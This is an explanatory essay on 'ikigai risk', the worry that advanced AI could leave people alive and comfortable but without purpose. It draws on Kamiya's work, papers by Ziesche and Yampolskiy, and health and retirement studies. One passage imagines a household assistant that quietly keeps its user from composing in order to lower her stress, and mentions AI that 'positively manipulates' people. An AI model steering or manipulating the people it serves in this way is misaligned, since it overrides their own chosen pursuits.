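# Ikigai risk: the danger that advanced AI leaves humans without purpose

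## What ikigai risk means and where the idea came from

Ikigai risk, or i-risk, is the risk of a future in which many people can no longer pursue their ikigai, the Japanese word for whatever makes a person's life worth living. Soenke Ziesche, a computer scientist with over twenty years of work for the United Nations, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, introduced the term in 2020 in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI and of human enhancements*. They meant it to complement two older terms, existential risk (x-risk) and suffering risk (s-risk). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Suffering risk is the risk of a future that contains suffering on an enormous scale. In an i-risk future, people survive and do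 not suffer severely, but many have lost what made their lives worth living.

A composer in such a future has a house, good medical care and no bills to worry about, because AI runs the economy. She can still write a string quartet, but an AI system writes a better one in seconds, and her friends listen to that one. Her brother trained as a doctor and has no patients. Her neighbour used to teach the children on the street, who now learn faster from machines. All three are healthy and unafraid, but they can't think of anything worth doing.

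### The source and the feeling

The word ikigai covers both the things that make life worth living and the feeling they produce. *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, a follow-up by Ziesche and Yampolskiy from shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, separates the two with terms from the psychiatrist Mieko Kamiya, whose 1966 book brought the subject into Japanese research. Ikigai taishō are the activities, people or situations from which someone draws ikigai, and ikigai kan is the feeling itself. The distinction matters for i-risk because AI threatens the feeling only through its sources. If a machine takes over someone's work, that person loses one source, and whether they also lose the feeling depends on what other sources they have.

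According to Kamiya, most people have many other sources of ikigai. Her examples in the sample translation, Misuzu Shobo's *Ikigai ni Tsuite* (2022), include gardening, knitting, pottery and helping others, as well as odder pursuits such as collecting books connected with Goethe. An ikigai doesn't have to be profitable or practical. People take one up because they want to, and it has to suit them, so they can't borrow someone else's. It also orders a person's values and creates a kind of inner world for them to live in. Some people don't notice that they have one. In Kamiya's survey of housewives, 6% reported no particular ikigai, and some of those added that they were happy just being alive.

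Kamiya came to the question through people whose basic needs the state already met. At Nagashima Aiseien, a leprosy sanatorium on an island in the Seto Inland Sea, she gave a sentence-completion test to 180 male patients with mild symptoms. About half wrote that they had no hope or goals for the future. They had food, clothing, shelter, and some means of work and leisure, yet a feeling of insignificance distressed them most. This is uncomfortably close to what i-risk describes, but many of these men were also old, lived with the aftereffects of the disease or had families who would not accept them, and machines had not surpassed their abilities. A few patients living in the same confinement wrote of joy. One of them, a man of 39 who walked on crutches and died a few years later, wanted above all to love people more.

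### The four circles

Many people outside Japan know ikigai from a diagram of four overlapping circles: what you love, what you are good at, what the world needs and what you can be paid for. Ikigai is where all four overlap. Sartore, Buisine and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Cognitive-Motivational Model of Ikigai (Purpose in Life) in the Workplace*, found no scientific source for the diagram. An earlier version, which they trace to Zuzunaga in 2012, had "propósito", Spanish for purpose, at its centre. A 2009 TED talk had told a mostly North American audience that ikigai was a reason for long lives in Okinawa. The 2012 diagram and the talk may have inspired a 2014 blog post by Winn, who kept the circles and wrote "ikigai" in the middle.

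The circle for pay fits Japanese usage worst. Sartore and colleagues point out that people can have ikigai without financial reward, in family life or leisure as well as at work, and that the Japanese literature, with one exception, leaves out economic rewards. They also report that scholars have not agreed on a definition of ikigai, so neither reading is the official one.

How large i-risk looks depends heavily on which reading of ikigai one takes. If AI did all paid work, the diagram's circle for pay would be empty, so the four circles would have no common overlap and, by definition, nobody would have ikigai. On Kamiya's account, people would lose one kind of source, which is important to some of them, but would keep unpaid sources such as gardening. Concluding that nobody would have ikigai on her account requires a further argument that AI would spoil the unpaid sources too.

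Ziesche and Yampolskiy complain that Western popularisers often misinterpret ikigai. Yet when Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy to explain i-risk on his podcast in June 2024, Yampolskiy roughly followed the popular four-circle diagram. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he described ikigai as something that lets you make money, that you are good at and that society says it needs. He then talked about occupations, especially those of intellectuals. The newsletter writer Kentz also defines i-risk through the four circles in *The Rise of Ikigai Risk*. A good part of the term's audience has therefore met it in the version that Ziesche and Yampolskiy reject.

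### From time-use research to a named risk

In *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, an episode of the Ikigai Podcast, Ziesche says that he came up with the term "ikigai risk". He says he learned the word "ikigai" from his Japanese wife. At the time, he was following developments in AI and in extended reality (XR), an umbrella term for virtual, augmented and mixed reality, and he worried that people might run short of fulfilling things to do.

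He turned to time-use research, which records how long people spend on their various activities. It sorts the day into four parts:

- necessary time, for looking after oneself
- contracted time, for work or study
- committed time, for family and home
- free time, which is whatever remains

Ziesche expects new technology to reduce contracted and committed time and increase free time, so he concludes that people may lose activities that were their ikigai.

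The step is less obvious than it sounds, since most of Kamiya's modest examples belong to free time. It holds for people who find their ikigai in work that technology would take over, such as nursing on a ward or cooking for their children. Others could gain from the change. In a footnote to the *Mapping* paper, Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention people who have found their ikigai but are too busy with other obligations to pursue it, and more free time would help them do so.

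The 2020 paper appeared at a workshop on the ethics of AI and XR, part of a conference on AI and virtual reality. In its abstract, Ziesche and Yampolskiy apply "i-risk" to undesirable scenarios in which "humans and potentially also other minds" lose the pursuit of their individual ikigai. They set out problems and goals for three fields, including human enhancement (together with XR) and AI safety. For human enhancement, Ziesche gave the example on the podcast of technologies that act on the brain and might end depression, but might also leave people with only happiness, and so without balance in their lives. For AI safety, the task is to build "ikigai-friendly" AI, whose goals are compatible with people finding and following their ikigai.

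The third field, AI welfare, explains the phrase about other minds. It deals with the possibility that digital beings could be sentient and suffer. If such beings exist and can have something like an ikigai, they can presumably lose it too. This part of the idea has developed little since, although the pair's later book has an appendix titled "Potential future ikigai: To support needy digital minds", which suggests, more hopefully, that humans could find purpose in caring for such minds.

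The definition also shifted slightly between the two papers. The 2020 abstract concerns people who cannot pursue their *individual* ikigai. The *Mapping* paper describes scenarios in which a large number of people have no ikigai at all. A translator who loses her profession to AI but finds equal satisfaction in coaching a football team has lost her individual ikigai, but she still has one. The later definition is stricter and describes a graver risk, but that risk is harder to establish because one would also have to show that people cannot find a replacement for what they lost.

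### Uptake since 2020

The term spread slowly, at first even in Yampolskiy's own writing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed objections to worrying about AI but did not discuss i-risk. It cited the ikigai paper once, in a batch of publications meant to show that safety research is already possible. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, has thirteen chapters, none with ikigai in its title, though one is titled "Skepticism" and another "Personal Universes", his proposal of a separate virtual world for each person.

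The Fridman interview, which introduced Yampolskiy as the author of that book, had a separate segment on i-risk. In the interview, he sorted bad outcomes into x-risk, where everyone is dead; s-risk, where everyone wishes they were dead; and i-risk, "where we lost our meaning". *Considerations on the AI Endgame*, a 2025 collection by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, reprinted the 2020 paper and the *Mapping* paper as consecutive chapters.

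Others have taken up the idea, mostly in passing. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas textbook, give i-risk one paragraph, labelled "optional note". They describe people who are safe and comfortable "but existentially adrift", and doubt whether meaning that society preserves artificially could satisfy anyone. They cite only Yampolskiy's 2024 work for the idea and do not mention Ziesche's. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, includes a related risk without using the word "ikigai". It lists losing the ability to shape "a fulfilling life trajectory" under loss of human agency and autonomy.

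Bostrom independently took up the same subject in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, where he asks what would give life meaning if advanced AI went well and nobody had to work. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) calls this the "existentialist" threat of superintelligence, as distinct from the existential one. The notice for an August 2025 interview, *Soenke Ziesche – IkigAI & AI, Ikigai Risk* (2025), lists the connection between Bostrom's book and i-risk among the topics.

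### Is it a separate kind of risk?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy call i-risks "a distinct level of risks", supplementary to x-risks and s-risks. They describe x-risk as extinction, and by that definition the distinction is easy to accept, because people in an i-risk future are still alive. But Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which they cite for x-risk, defines it more broadly, as any outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

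People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and an existential risk is both global and terminal. Terminal outcomes include those that leave people alive but irreversibly cripple their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to", as a lifetime prison sentence does for a single person. Endurable harms are those that victims can recover from or find ways to cope with, and they include even a worldwide dark age if it passes.

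In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) later added a class called "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He also remarked that most discussion of existential risk until then had dealt only with extinction, so Ziesche and Yampolskiy were following a common habit.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of i-risk does not mention permanence and requires only that many people be affected. Therefore, only some i-risk futures meet Bostrom's test.

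| I-risk future | Existential in Bostrom's sense? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and writers in some countries lose their callings to AI | No | The loss is local |
| A generation or two everywhere lacks purpose, then people find new sources | No | The loss is global, but humanity recovers |
| People everywhere lose their callings for good but keep friends, gardens and games | Unclear | The answer depends on what counts as a drastic loss |
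| Humans lack purpose for good while digital minds flourish | Probably not | Other minds still realise the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life |
| No human or digital mind can ever again find anything worth doing | Yes | The loss is global, permanent and drastic |

The two readings of ikigai give different answers for the third row. On the four-circle reading, those people have no ikigai, and the case is fully an i-risk. Kamiya would find plenty of ikigai among them, and under the stricter definition in the *Mapping* paper the case would hardly count as i-risk. In the fourth row, Bostrom is concerned with intelligent life from Earth in any form, whereas Ziesche and Yampolskiy start from human beings and add other minds as a possibility. A future could therefore go very well by Bostrom's standard even if no human in it could find anything to do.

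The line between ikigai risk and s-risk is also unclear. The podcast page describes s-risk as people surviving with more suffering than before, so a world full of people as unhappy as Kamiya's patients would qualify. The usual threshold is far higher. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, quotes Althaus and Gloor's 2016 definition, which requires suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", far more than widespread boredom and despair on one planet would cause.

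Like i-risk, s-risk overlaps with Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish accept that s-risks are existential risks in Bostrom's original sense, but find the separate name useful as a reminder that some catastrophes are frightening because of the experiences they contain. I-risk can be defended in a similar way, which is better than claiming that it is a distinct level of risk. Bostrom's categories rank outcomes by size and permanence, while "i-risk" identifies what people have lost, whether the loss is small or total.

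The term also covers a case that current classifications can miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the broad definition of existential AI risk but sorts catastrophes into three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and disempowerment (the permanent loss of meaningful human influence). None of these describes a thriving civilisation whose people still govern themselves but have nothing left that they think is worth doing.

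## How AI could take away people's reasons to live

The argument that AI could lead to such a future has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI comes to outperform people at nearly everything.
2. The activities that gave people purpose then disappear or lose their point.
3. Nothing adequate replaces them.
4. So many people are left without ikigai.

A shorter version of this argument often appears in public debates about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes this one to four speakers: AI displaces workers, work is a central source of identity and purpose, so displaced people face a crisis that income, leisure or redistribution can't fully fix. This version covers only paid work, whereas Ziesche and Yampolskiy are concerned with anything a person lives for.

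They are less committed to the third premise than to the other two. Their *Mapping* paper says only that people who lose their activities to AI "may struggle" to find a reason to get up in the morning. Most of the paper is about virtual activities that could replace the lost ones.

In late 2026, the first premise is not yet true, though AI is improving fast at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of each task by how long people took to complete it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer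 and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in this update, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful.

People can lose their work well before AI outperforms them at everything. A company that needs music for an advertisement may replace its composer with an AI system that is only adequate but almost free. People can also keep work that AI does better, as when a couple hires a human band for their wedding because they want people on the stage.

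### Five ways to lose an ikigai

The composer described earlier could lose her ikigai in five ways, and only some of them require AI to write better music than she does.

AI could take away a person's reason to live by eliminating their job. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect most losses of ikigai to happen this way, and they list composing among the creative professions that generative AI will probably make obsolete. Suppose a composer wrote film scores and the studio now generates them with AI. She can still compose, but she loses her income, her colleagues, and the recording sessions where forty players performed her music.

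The composer may keep writing music at home but find it pointless. Ziesche and Yampolskiy write that continuing such work as a hobby "will be frustrating" if AI systems produce better pieces in much less time. They cite no evidence for this, and it isn't obvious. She has always known that Beethoven's quartets were better than hers, and she wrote hers anyway. If AI discourages her more than Beethoven did, it is probably because AI can write a new quartet the same day to suit her friends' exact tastes.

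As a result, nobody needs her music, which is a different loss. Her friends used to ask her for a piece when one of them got married, and now they ask a machine. She may enjoy every hour at the piano and not mind the comparison, but no one is waiting for the result. Someone who composes purely for pleasure would hardly notice, but someone who composes for other people would lose most of her reason to do it.

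An AI that isn't "ikigai-friendly" may also keep the composer from her work. For example, a household assistant trained to keep her stress low might fill her evenings with pleasant distractions because composing makes her tense, so that she never finishes anything. It could do this without knowing anything about music. On the Ikigai Podcast, Ziesche connects ikigai with value alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue goals that match human values. In his view, ikigai-friendly AI would use data about people to help them find an ikigai, including ones they had never considered. He also thinks AI could "positively manipulate" people into doing things that are good for their environment. Such manipulation is hard to distinguish from obstruction. A system that steers the composer from quartets to planting trees helps the planet but takes her away from the ikigai she chose.

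The notice for Ziesche's 2025 interview, *IkigAI & AI, Ikigai Risk (IRisk)*, includes the question of whether a superintelligent AI that lacks ikigai kan would care if people flourish. Such an AI might feel no concern, but its developers could still train it to leave room for people's pursuits. The assistant in the example does harm because of the goal its developers gave it.

Finally, the composer could lose her own capacity to care about music. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) is about "human enfeeblement", the AI researcher Stuart Russell's name for a long-term risk of advanced AI. Rousse treats care as a set of skills that people can cultivate and that make life worth living, and worries that AI erodes those skills. On this account, the composer could keep her job and her audience and still lose her ikigai, because she has let machines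 do so much that the music no longer matters to her.

### How much depends on being needed

The Ikigai-9 is a questionnaire of nine statements that measures how strongly a person feels ikigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy reproduce it as one of the few measures available. Three statements are about having an impact on others, contributing to them or being needed by them. The other six are about the person's own interests, growth and state of mind. None of the nine is about pay or being better than other people at something.

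Suppose the composer rates each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The scores below are invented, and the statements are shortened.

| Statement | Before AI | Nobody needs her music | The loss spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have an impact on someone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| I contribute to someone or to society | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Something or someone needs me | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| My life is rich and fulfilled | 4 | 4 | 2 |
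| Many things interest me | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I want to develop myself | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I often feel happy | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I want to learn or start something new | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I have room in my mind | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **36** | **27** | **19** |

When nobody needs her music, her total falls by a quarter, which is a serious loss but still leaves her far above the minimum of 9. Even this column probably overstates the loss, because one person is enough to satisfy each of the first three statements. If her daughter wants her there at bedtime, all three can stay high however well machines write quartets. To bring them down to 1, AI would also have to replace her as a mother and a friend. The notice for Ziesche's interview raises that prospect when it mentions AI systems that are "more engaging than our friends".

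Ikigai risk therefore depends heavily on whether the loss spreads, as in the last column. It might spread, since Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, reports an argument by Kim and Scheller-Wolf that losing work has psychological "spillover effects" that undermine meaning in leisure and private life too. A simple total also gives every statement the same weight, while for some people all the others may depend on being needed. The wording of the questionnaire can't show how often that is true. It shows only that AI superiority bears directly on three of the nine statements, and on those only if nobody else depends on her.

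### Yampolskiy's version and the chess objection

Yampolskiy described a far more complete loss on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he followed the popular diagram and treated ikigai as a skill that is needed and paid for. His example was an artist who no longer feels appreciated because machines make more competitive art. He then extended this to everyone: "We're not losing 10% of jobs. We're losing all jobs." He expected this to happen within one generation, too fast for people to work out how to live differently.

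He left out the diagram's circle for what you love, which AI doesn't take away simply by being better at it. On his reading, the argument is short, because once a machine does a job better and for less money, the worker loses the pay and society no longer needs the worker, whatever the worker feels about the job. On Kamiya's reading, the argument also has to cover unpaid sources of ikigai.

The popular reading of ikigai, as a paid and needed skill, makes the premises easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. By that definition, a retired woman who grows vegetables and looks after her grandchildren has no ikigai, and neither does any child, yet nobody thinks their lives are a catastrophe. Full automation would certainly end ikigai in this sense, but that might not be so terrible. If ikigai instead means whatever makes life worth living, losing it would be terrible, but the end of paid jobs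 doesn't prove that we would lose it. The argument fails if it uses the first meaning in the premises and the second in the conclusion.

Fridman objected that people still play each other at chess even though machines are far better at it. He suggested that they could do the same with other games and competitions, and "let the AI focus on the productivity". Yampolskiy replied, "It's an option", and moved on to personal universes without really contesting the point. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly notes that superhuman machines have done little damage to human excellence or meaning in sport, and takes this as some indication that competition between humans may be enough.

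Chess is a good counterexample to the idea that an activity must lose its point once a machine does it better. Chess club members know that a phone could beat them all, and they still care who wins.

One argument concerns the speed of change. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who contrasts adjusting to the washing machine and the dishwasher one by one over a lifetime with going through "the progress of a century" in five years. Such rapid change would make life harder for the people who live through it, but games might still give them, or their children, purpose once they had adjusted.

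The chess example is also limited in scale. AI surpassed chess players at one game, but the rest of their lives went on as before, and they could still be useful at work. If AI took over all useful work, people would have to get much more of their sense of purpose from games and other pastimes, and the survival of chess doesn't show that they could.

The strongest objection is that playing is different from being needed. Chess spectators don't need the moves. They come to watch people play, and a stronger machine doesn't change that. But patients want to get well, so if an AI system diagnoses more accurately, a doctor who insists on diagnosing them herself for her own satisfaction puts their health at risk. Chess is therefore evidence that people can go on enjoying an activity they value for the performance, but it is little evidence about work they value for its results. The composer's work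 is somewhere in between. The film studio only wanted a score, but the four friends who play together on Thursdays may want her quartet because she wrote it.

Games create some need for their players, as a string quartet does for its viola player. A rule that only people may play is an example of the "artificial constraints" that Grey and Segerie mention as one way of preserving human relevance. The need is still real, because the other three musicians can't play the piece if the viola player stays at home.

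### Making a difference

Philosophers have also debated this problem, but mostly in terms of meaning in life, which differs somewhat from ikigai. Nyholm and Rüther (2023) explain in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* that many philosophers separate meaning from a person's own well-being and connect it with values beyond oneself, such as raising children wisely or advancing knowledge. Someone could therefore feel plenty of ikigai in a life that these philosophers would consider lacking in meaning. Their arguments apply to i-risk only to the extent that people's feelings of ikigai depend on whether their lives have this kind of meaning.

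The philosopher John Danaher's "severance problem" most closely matches the fear of no longer being needed. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* explains that many people want to make a difference, and that full automation would cut the link between their effort and any improvement in the world. On this account, people make a difference only if the world would be worse had they not acted. A doctor's work makes no difference if AI would treat her patients just as well without her.

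That is a demanding test, and many people already come close to failing it. When a nurse calls in sick, colleagues cover the shift, and the patients may be fine. Usually somebody still has to do extra work, perhaps a second night on the ward. An AI system with spare capacity would remove even that burden. Personal relationships do much better on the test, because if a father misses his daughter's school concert, a robot in his seat doesn't make up for his absence.

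Danaher is optimistic about the end of paid work. Nyholm and Rüther report his view that an overwhelming number of people have reasons to hate their jobs, and that they could find meaning in games with trivial goals instead. They call AI a "meaning-booster" when it frees people for better things in this way. The opposite is a "meaningfulness gap", in which AI takes over a meaningful task and the person has nothing else meaningful to do. AI is a booster only if it takes over the less meaningful activities and leaves the meaningful ones to people. Ziesche and Yampolskiy doubt that it will take over only the less meaningful ones. But an AI that can compose doesn't stop anyone from composing. Employers will often give the task to AI, but a composer can still decide for herself whether to compose at home.

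Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement helps distinguish being outclassed by AI from delegating work to it. Nyholm and Rüther set out its four conditions: the result is valuable, the person plays an important part in causing it, producing it takes effort, and the person does the work voluntarily and enthusiastically. A composer who writes a good quartet meets all four, even if a machine writes a better one. If she instead asks a machine for five drafts and picks the best, she has contributed little and made hardly any effort, so on this account the quartet is not her achievement.

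Meaning need not come from achievement. Nyholm and Rüther also describe Knell and Rüther's argument for more receptive ways of living, a modern version of Aristotle's contemplative life. If listening closely to great music can give life meaning, then the composer would gain as well as lose when a machine writes better quartets.

### Can new sources replace old ones?

Scripter addresses the third premise, that nothing adequate replaces what people lose. The usual objection is that people still have sport, family, friends, clubs and hobbies, some of which are better than work. Scripter accepts that these are real sources of meaning but doubts that displaced workers can simply switch to them.

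Part of the reason is that in a society where a job is a mark of respect, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as losers. The other part is that people build their commitments and identities over years, which Scripter calls the "thickness" of meaning. Scripter's example is a trucker who has made life on the road part of who he is and then loses his job to self-driving trucks. Singing in a choir may be a good source of meaning, but it may not be one for him. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem". A displaced designer might likewise lack the training to find consolation in playing music.

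Scripter also introduces two terms for losses that automation could cause. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of an entire kind of source, such as a skill or a role. The composer suffers a whack if her studio dismisses her. It is a wipe if studios everywhere stop hiring composers, and she then can't recover by finding a similar job.

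This is a convincing account of what would happen to many people mid-career, and it explains why an income alone wouldn't make up for the loss. It supports a temporary i-risk much better than a permanent one. Scripter limits the argument to a transitional period in which many people still have jobs, and grants that some will adapt easily and that people can form new identities. Lederman, whom Scripter cites, adds that later generations who have never known work may have nothing to lament.

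Yampolskiy claims that losing all jobs would be much worse than losing a tenth of them. More people would lose a source of meaning, but each might feel less shame, since much of the shame of unemployment comes from being out of work among people who aren't. Scripter reports Bostrom's argument that the harms of joblessness may not apply to a world where nobody has worked for a long time.

As Scripter summarises Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, AI could eventually make many activities outside work unnecessary too. If a drug kept everyone fit, nobody would need to exercise for their health, though some would still enjoy a run. The threat to ikigai therefore extends beyond jobs to the hobbies and family life that are supposed to replace them. But Bostrom also considers forces that could keep people working indefinitely: new desires, ambitious social projects and the endless pursuit of status. Competition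 for status can survive any amount of automation because a machine can't, for example, make a composer the best human composer in her town. Most competitors would have to lose, however, so competing for status could keep them all busy without making their lives feel worth living.

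## What studies of purpose, work and AI show

Researchers have studied parts of this argument, but none of them set out to study i-risk, so their results bear on it only indirectly. Epidemiologists have studied whether people who lack ikigai die sooner, psychologists have compared purpose among working and retired people, and three mathematicians surveyed their own field just as AI began to solve its open problems.

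### Ikigai and health

The main evidence that lacking ikigai harms people comes from Japanese cohort studies, which survey a large group of people and then follow them for years. For *Sense of life worth living (Ikigai) and mortality in Japan*, Sone, Nakaya and colleagues asked 43,391 adults in the Ohsaki region, "Do you have ikigai in your life?" Health24 (2008) reported that 59% said yes, 36.4% weren't sure and 4.6% said no. Over the next seven years, 3,048 of the 43,391 participants died.

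People who said they did not have ikigai died at about 1.5 times the rate of those who said they did, according to a review by Trudel-Fitzgerald, Millstein and colleagues (2019), *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* If 60 out of 1,000 people with ikigai died, we would expect roughly 90 deaths among 1,000 similar people without it. Tohoku University's summary of its researchers' study, *生きがいと死亡リスクとの関連*, links lack of ikigai to deaths from circulatory disease, mainly strokes, and from external causes, most commonly suicide, but not to deaths from cancer or pneumonia.

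The people who weren't sure died at only 1.1 times the rate of those who said yes. This matters for i-risk because someone who is comfortable but adrift might well answer "not sure".

*Associations of ikigai as a positive psychological factor with all-cause mortality* (Tanno, Sakata and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in a nationwide study of 30,155 men and 43,117 women aged 40 to 79, who completed a questionnaire between 1988 and 1990. Over five years, the death rate was about 20% lower among both men and women with more ikigai. In the United States, *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* followed 12,998 adults over 50 and found a 46% lower risk of death among those with the most purpose than among those with the least. However, purpose is narrower than ikigai, which a person can also get from drinks with friends.

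These figures don't prove that ikigai keeps people alive, because illness could take away a person's ikigai and later kill them. A man with early heart disease might give up his vegetable garden, tell a researcher that he has no ikigai, and die of the disease three years later. In interviews for *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance*, one woman recalled feeling "rather meaningless" when she was ill. Sone and his team adjusted for how healthy people said they were, and the result held, but people don't always know that they are getting sick.

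Okuzono, Shiba and colleagues (2022) tried harder to rule this out in *Ikigai and Subsequent Health and Wellbeing Among Japanese Older Adults*. They used a national survey of people aged 65 and over who could still live independently. The survey asked about ikigai in 2013, and they compared 30 outcomes up to 2016. They adjusted for people's circumstances in 2010 and, where they had the data, for each person's score on the same outcome that year. The two samples contained 6,441 and 8,041 people.

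People with ikigai were 31% less likely to develop a functional disability. They were also 36% less likely to develop dementia, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The result for deaths was inconclusive. The best estimate was a 15% lower risk, but the data were compatible with anything from 40% lower to 19% higher. Only about 500 people had died in the three years, too few for a precise estimate. The links with physical health appeared only among men.

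Even this design leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Depressive symptoms and hopelessness in 2010 strongly predicted a lack of ikigai in 2013, so poor mental health and a lack of ikigai probably each contribute to the other. Okuzono and colleagues calculated that a hidden cause could explain away the disability result only if it were associated with both ikigai and disability by a factor of about 2.3 each, beyond everything they had measured. That would be a fairly strong hidden cause, but an undiagnosed illness could be one.

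Together, the studies make it plausible that lacking ikigai harms people's health, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took ikigai away. The cohorts compare people who have ikigai with people who don't, and Okuzono and colleagues had no record of when anyone acquired theirs. Ikigai risk is about people who lose it in a society where others are losing it too.

### How much purpose comes from work

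How much automation threatens ikigai depends partly on how much of it people find in their jobs. In the home-robot interviews, older Japanese people mostly named other sources. Of the 20 participants, 11 mentioned health, 10 family, 9 happiness and 6 helping others, while only 4 talked about pursuing goals or a sense of accomplishment. Twenty people are too few to generalise from, and at their age many have finished their careers. A 2026 paper on forest walking, *Associations of Happiness, Ikigai, and Enjoyment of Daily Life*, describes a wider mix, in which many people find ikigai in family or hobbies while others find it in their work and devote themselves to it.

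Seko and Hirano (2021), in *Predictors and Importance of Social Aspects in Ikigai among Older Women*, followed 132 healthy women aged 65 and over. Taking part in many activities with other people predicted greater ikigai, while physical function did not. Okuzono and colleagues tested the role of work more directly. People with ikigai in their sample were more likely to have a job, but after adjusting for other circumstances, the researchers found that having a job in 2010 did not predict having ikigai in 2013. AI could take over all of these people's jobs without necessarily disrupting their social activities. But they were all 65 or older, an age when society no longer expects people to work, so the finding may not hold for younger workers.

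Yampolskiy cites bored retirees as evidence of what life without work is like. For *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (2020), Best and Hill surveyed 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60. Fully retired people reported less purpose than those still working, which fits his view, but partly retired people reported about as much purpose as full-time workers. If a few shifts a week are enough, AI could take over a large share of work before purpose suffered.

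But the survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that retiring lowered anyone's purpose. Some people retire because they are ill or because their employer pushed them out, and they may have had less purpose before they retired. Retirement could even give purpose to people who hated their jobs, and the survey might still show retirees with less purpose than workers. Purpose also tends to fall a little with age, whether or not people stop working. *Maintaining Sense of Purpose in Midlife Predicts Better Physical Health* (Willroth and Mroczek, 2021) found a slight average decline during midlife in all three of its samples.

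Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*, summarise earlier research as showing that some people lose purpose after retiring and others don't. Some retirees also think they don't need a purpose. A man who spends his mornings fishing and his afternoons with his grandchildren may score low on a purpose scale and still have plenty of ikigai. Some retirees are bored, but that doesn't show that people in general need a job.

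Unemployment looks much worse than retirement, even though unemployed and retired people may spend their days in much the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the non-economic effects of unemployment as lower self-esteem, poorer health, less involvement in the community, and a higher chance of divorce and suicide. The paper treats retirees as an encouraging example, because people whose identity isn't tied to a job turn to community, care, learning and nature.

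One explanation is that the unemployed welder is breaking a social norm and the retired one isn't. But retirees also have a pension, usually knew retirement was coming, and can look back on decades of useful work. In a fully automated economy, a 25-year-old would have a retiree's free time and no shame about it, but no career to look back on, so neither today's unemployed nor today's retirees are a good model for that person.

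### Which jobs AI can reach

Danaher's optimism about automation depends on AI taking over the jobs that people dislike. This was a reasonable assumption for older kinds of automation. Earlier studies found that the most automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying, partly because they were repetitive and left little room for creativity. Those studies relied on estimates from 2013, well before generative AI.

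O'Neill and colleagues scored how satisfying and meaningful 417 occupations were by averaging two indicators from Payscale surveys. They compared these scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation, one by Frey and Osborne from 2013 and one by Eloundou and colleagues from 2023. With the 2013 estimates, more exposed jobs scored lower. With the 2023 estimates, the relationship weakened or even reversed. AI now threatens tasks done by teachers, therapists and senior executives, among others.

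This finding counts against the hope that AI will leave the best jobs to people. It does not show that work became less meaningful between 2013 and 2023, because those are the dates of the exposure estimates. The two teams also used different methods, which may explain part of the change. Nor does exposure to AI mean that a job will be lost. A therapist whose AI system writes up her notes may have more time for her patients, which would make her work more meaningful.

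### Chess, Go and mathematics

Chess and Go players have had longer than people in most fields to adjust to superior machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People still play both games, some for a living, but a game can survive even if some of its best players lose their reason to play it. Lee cited the machines' superiority as a reason for retiring in 2019.

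Mathematics became a third case in 2026, and the early reaction was much worse. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

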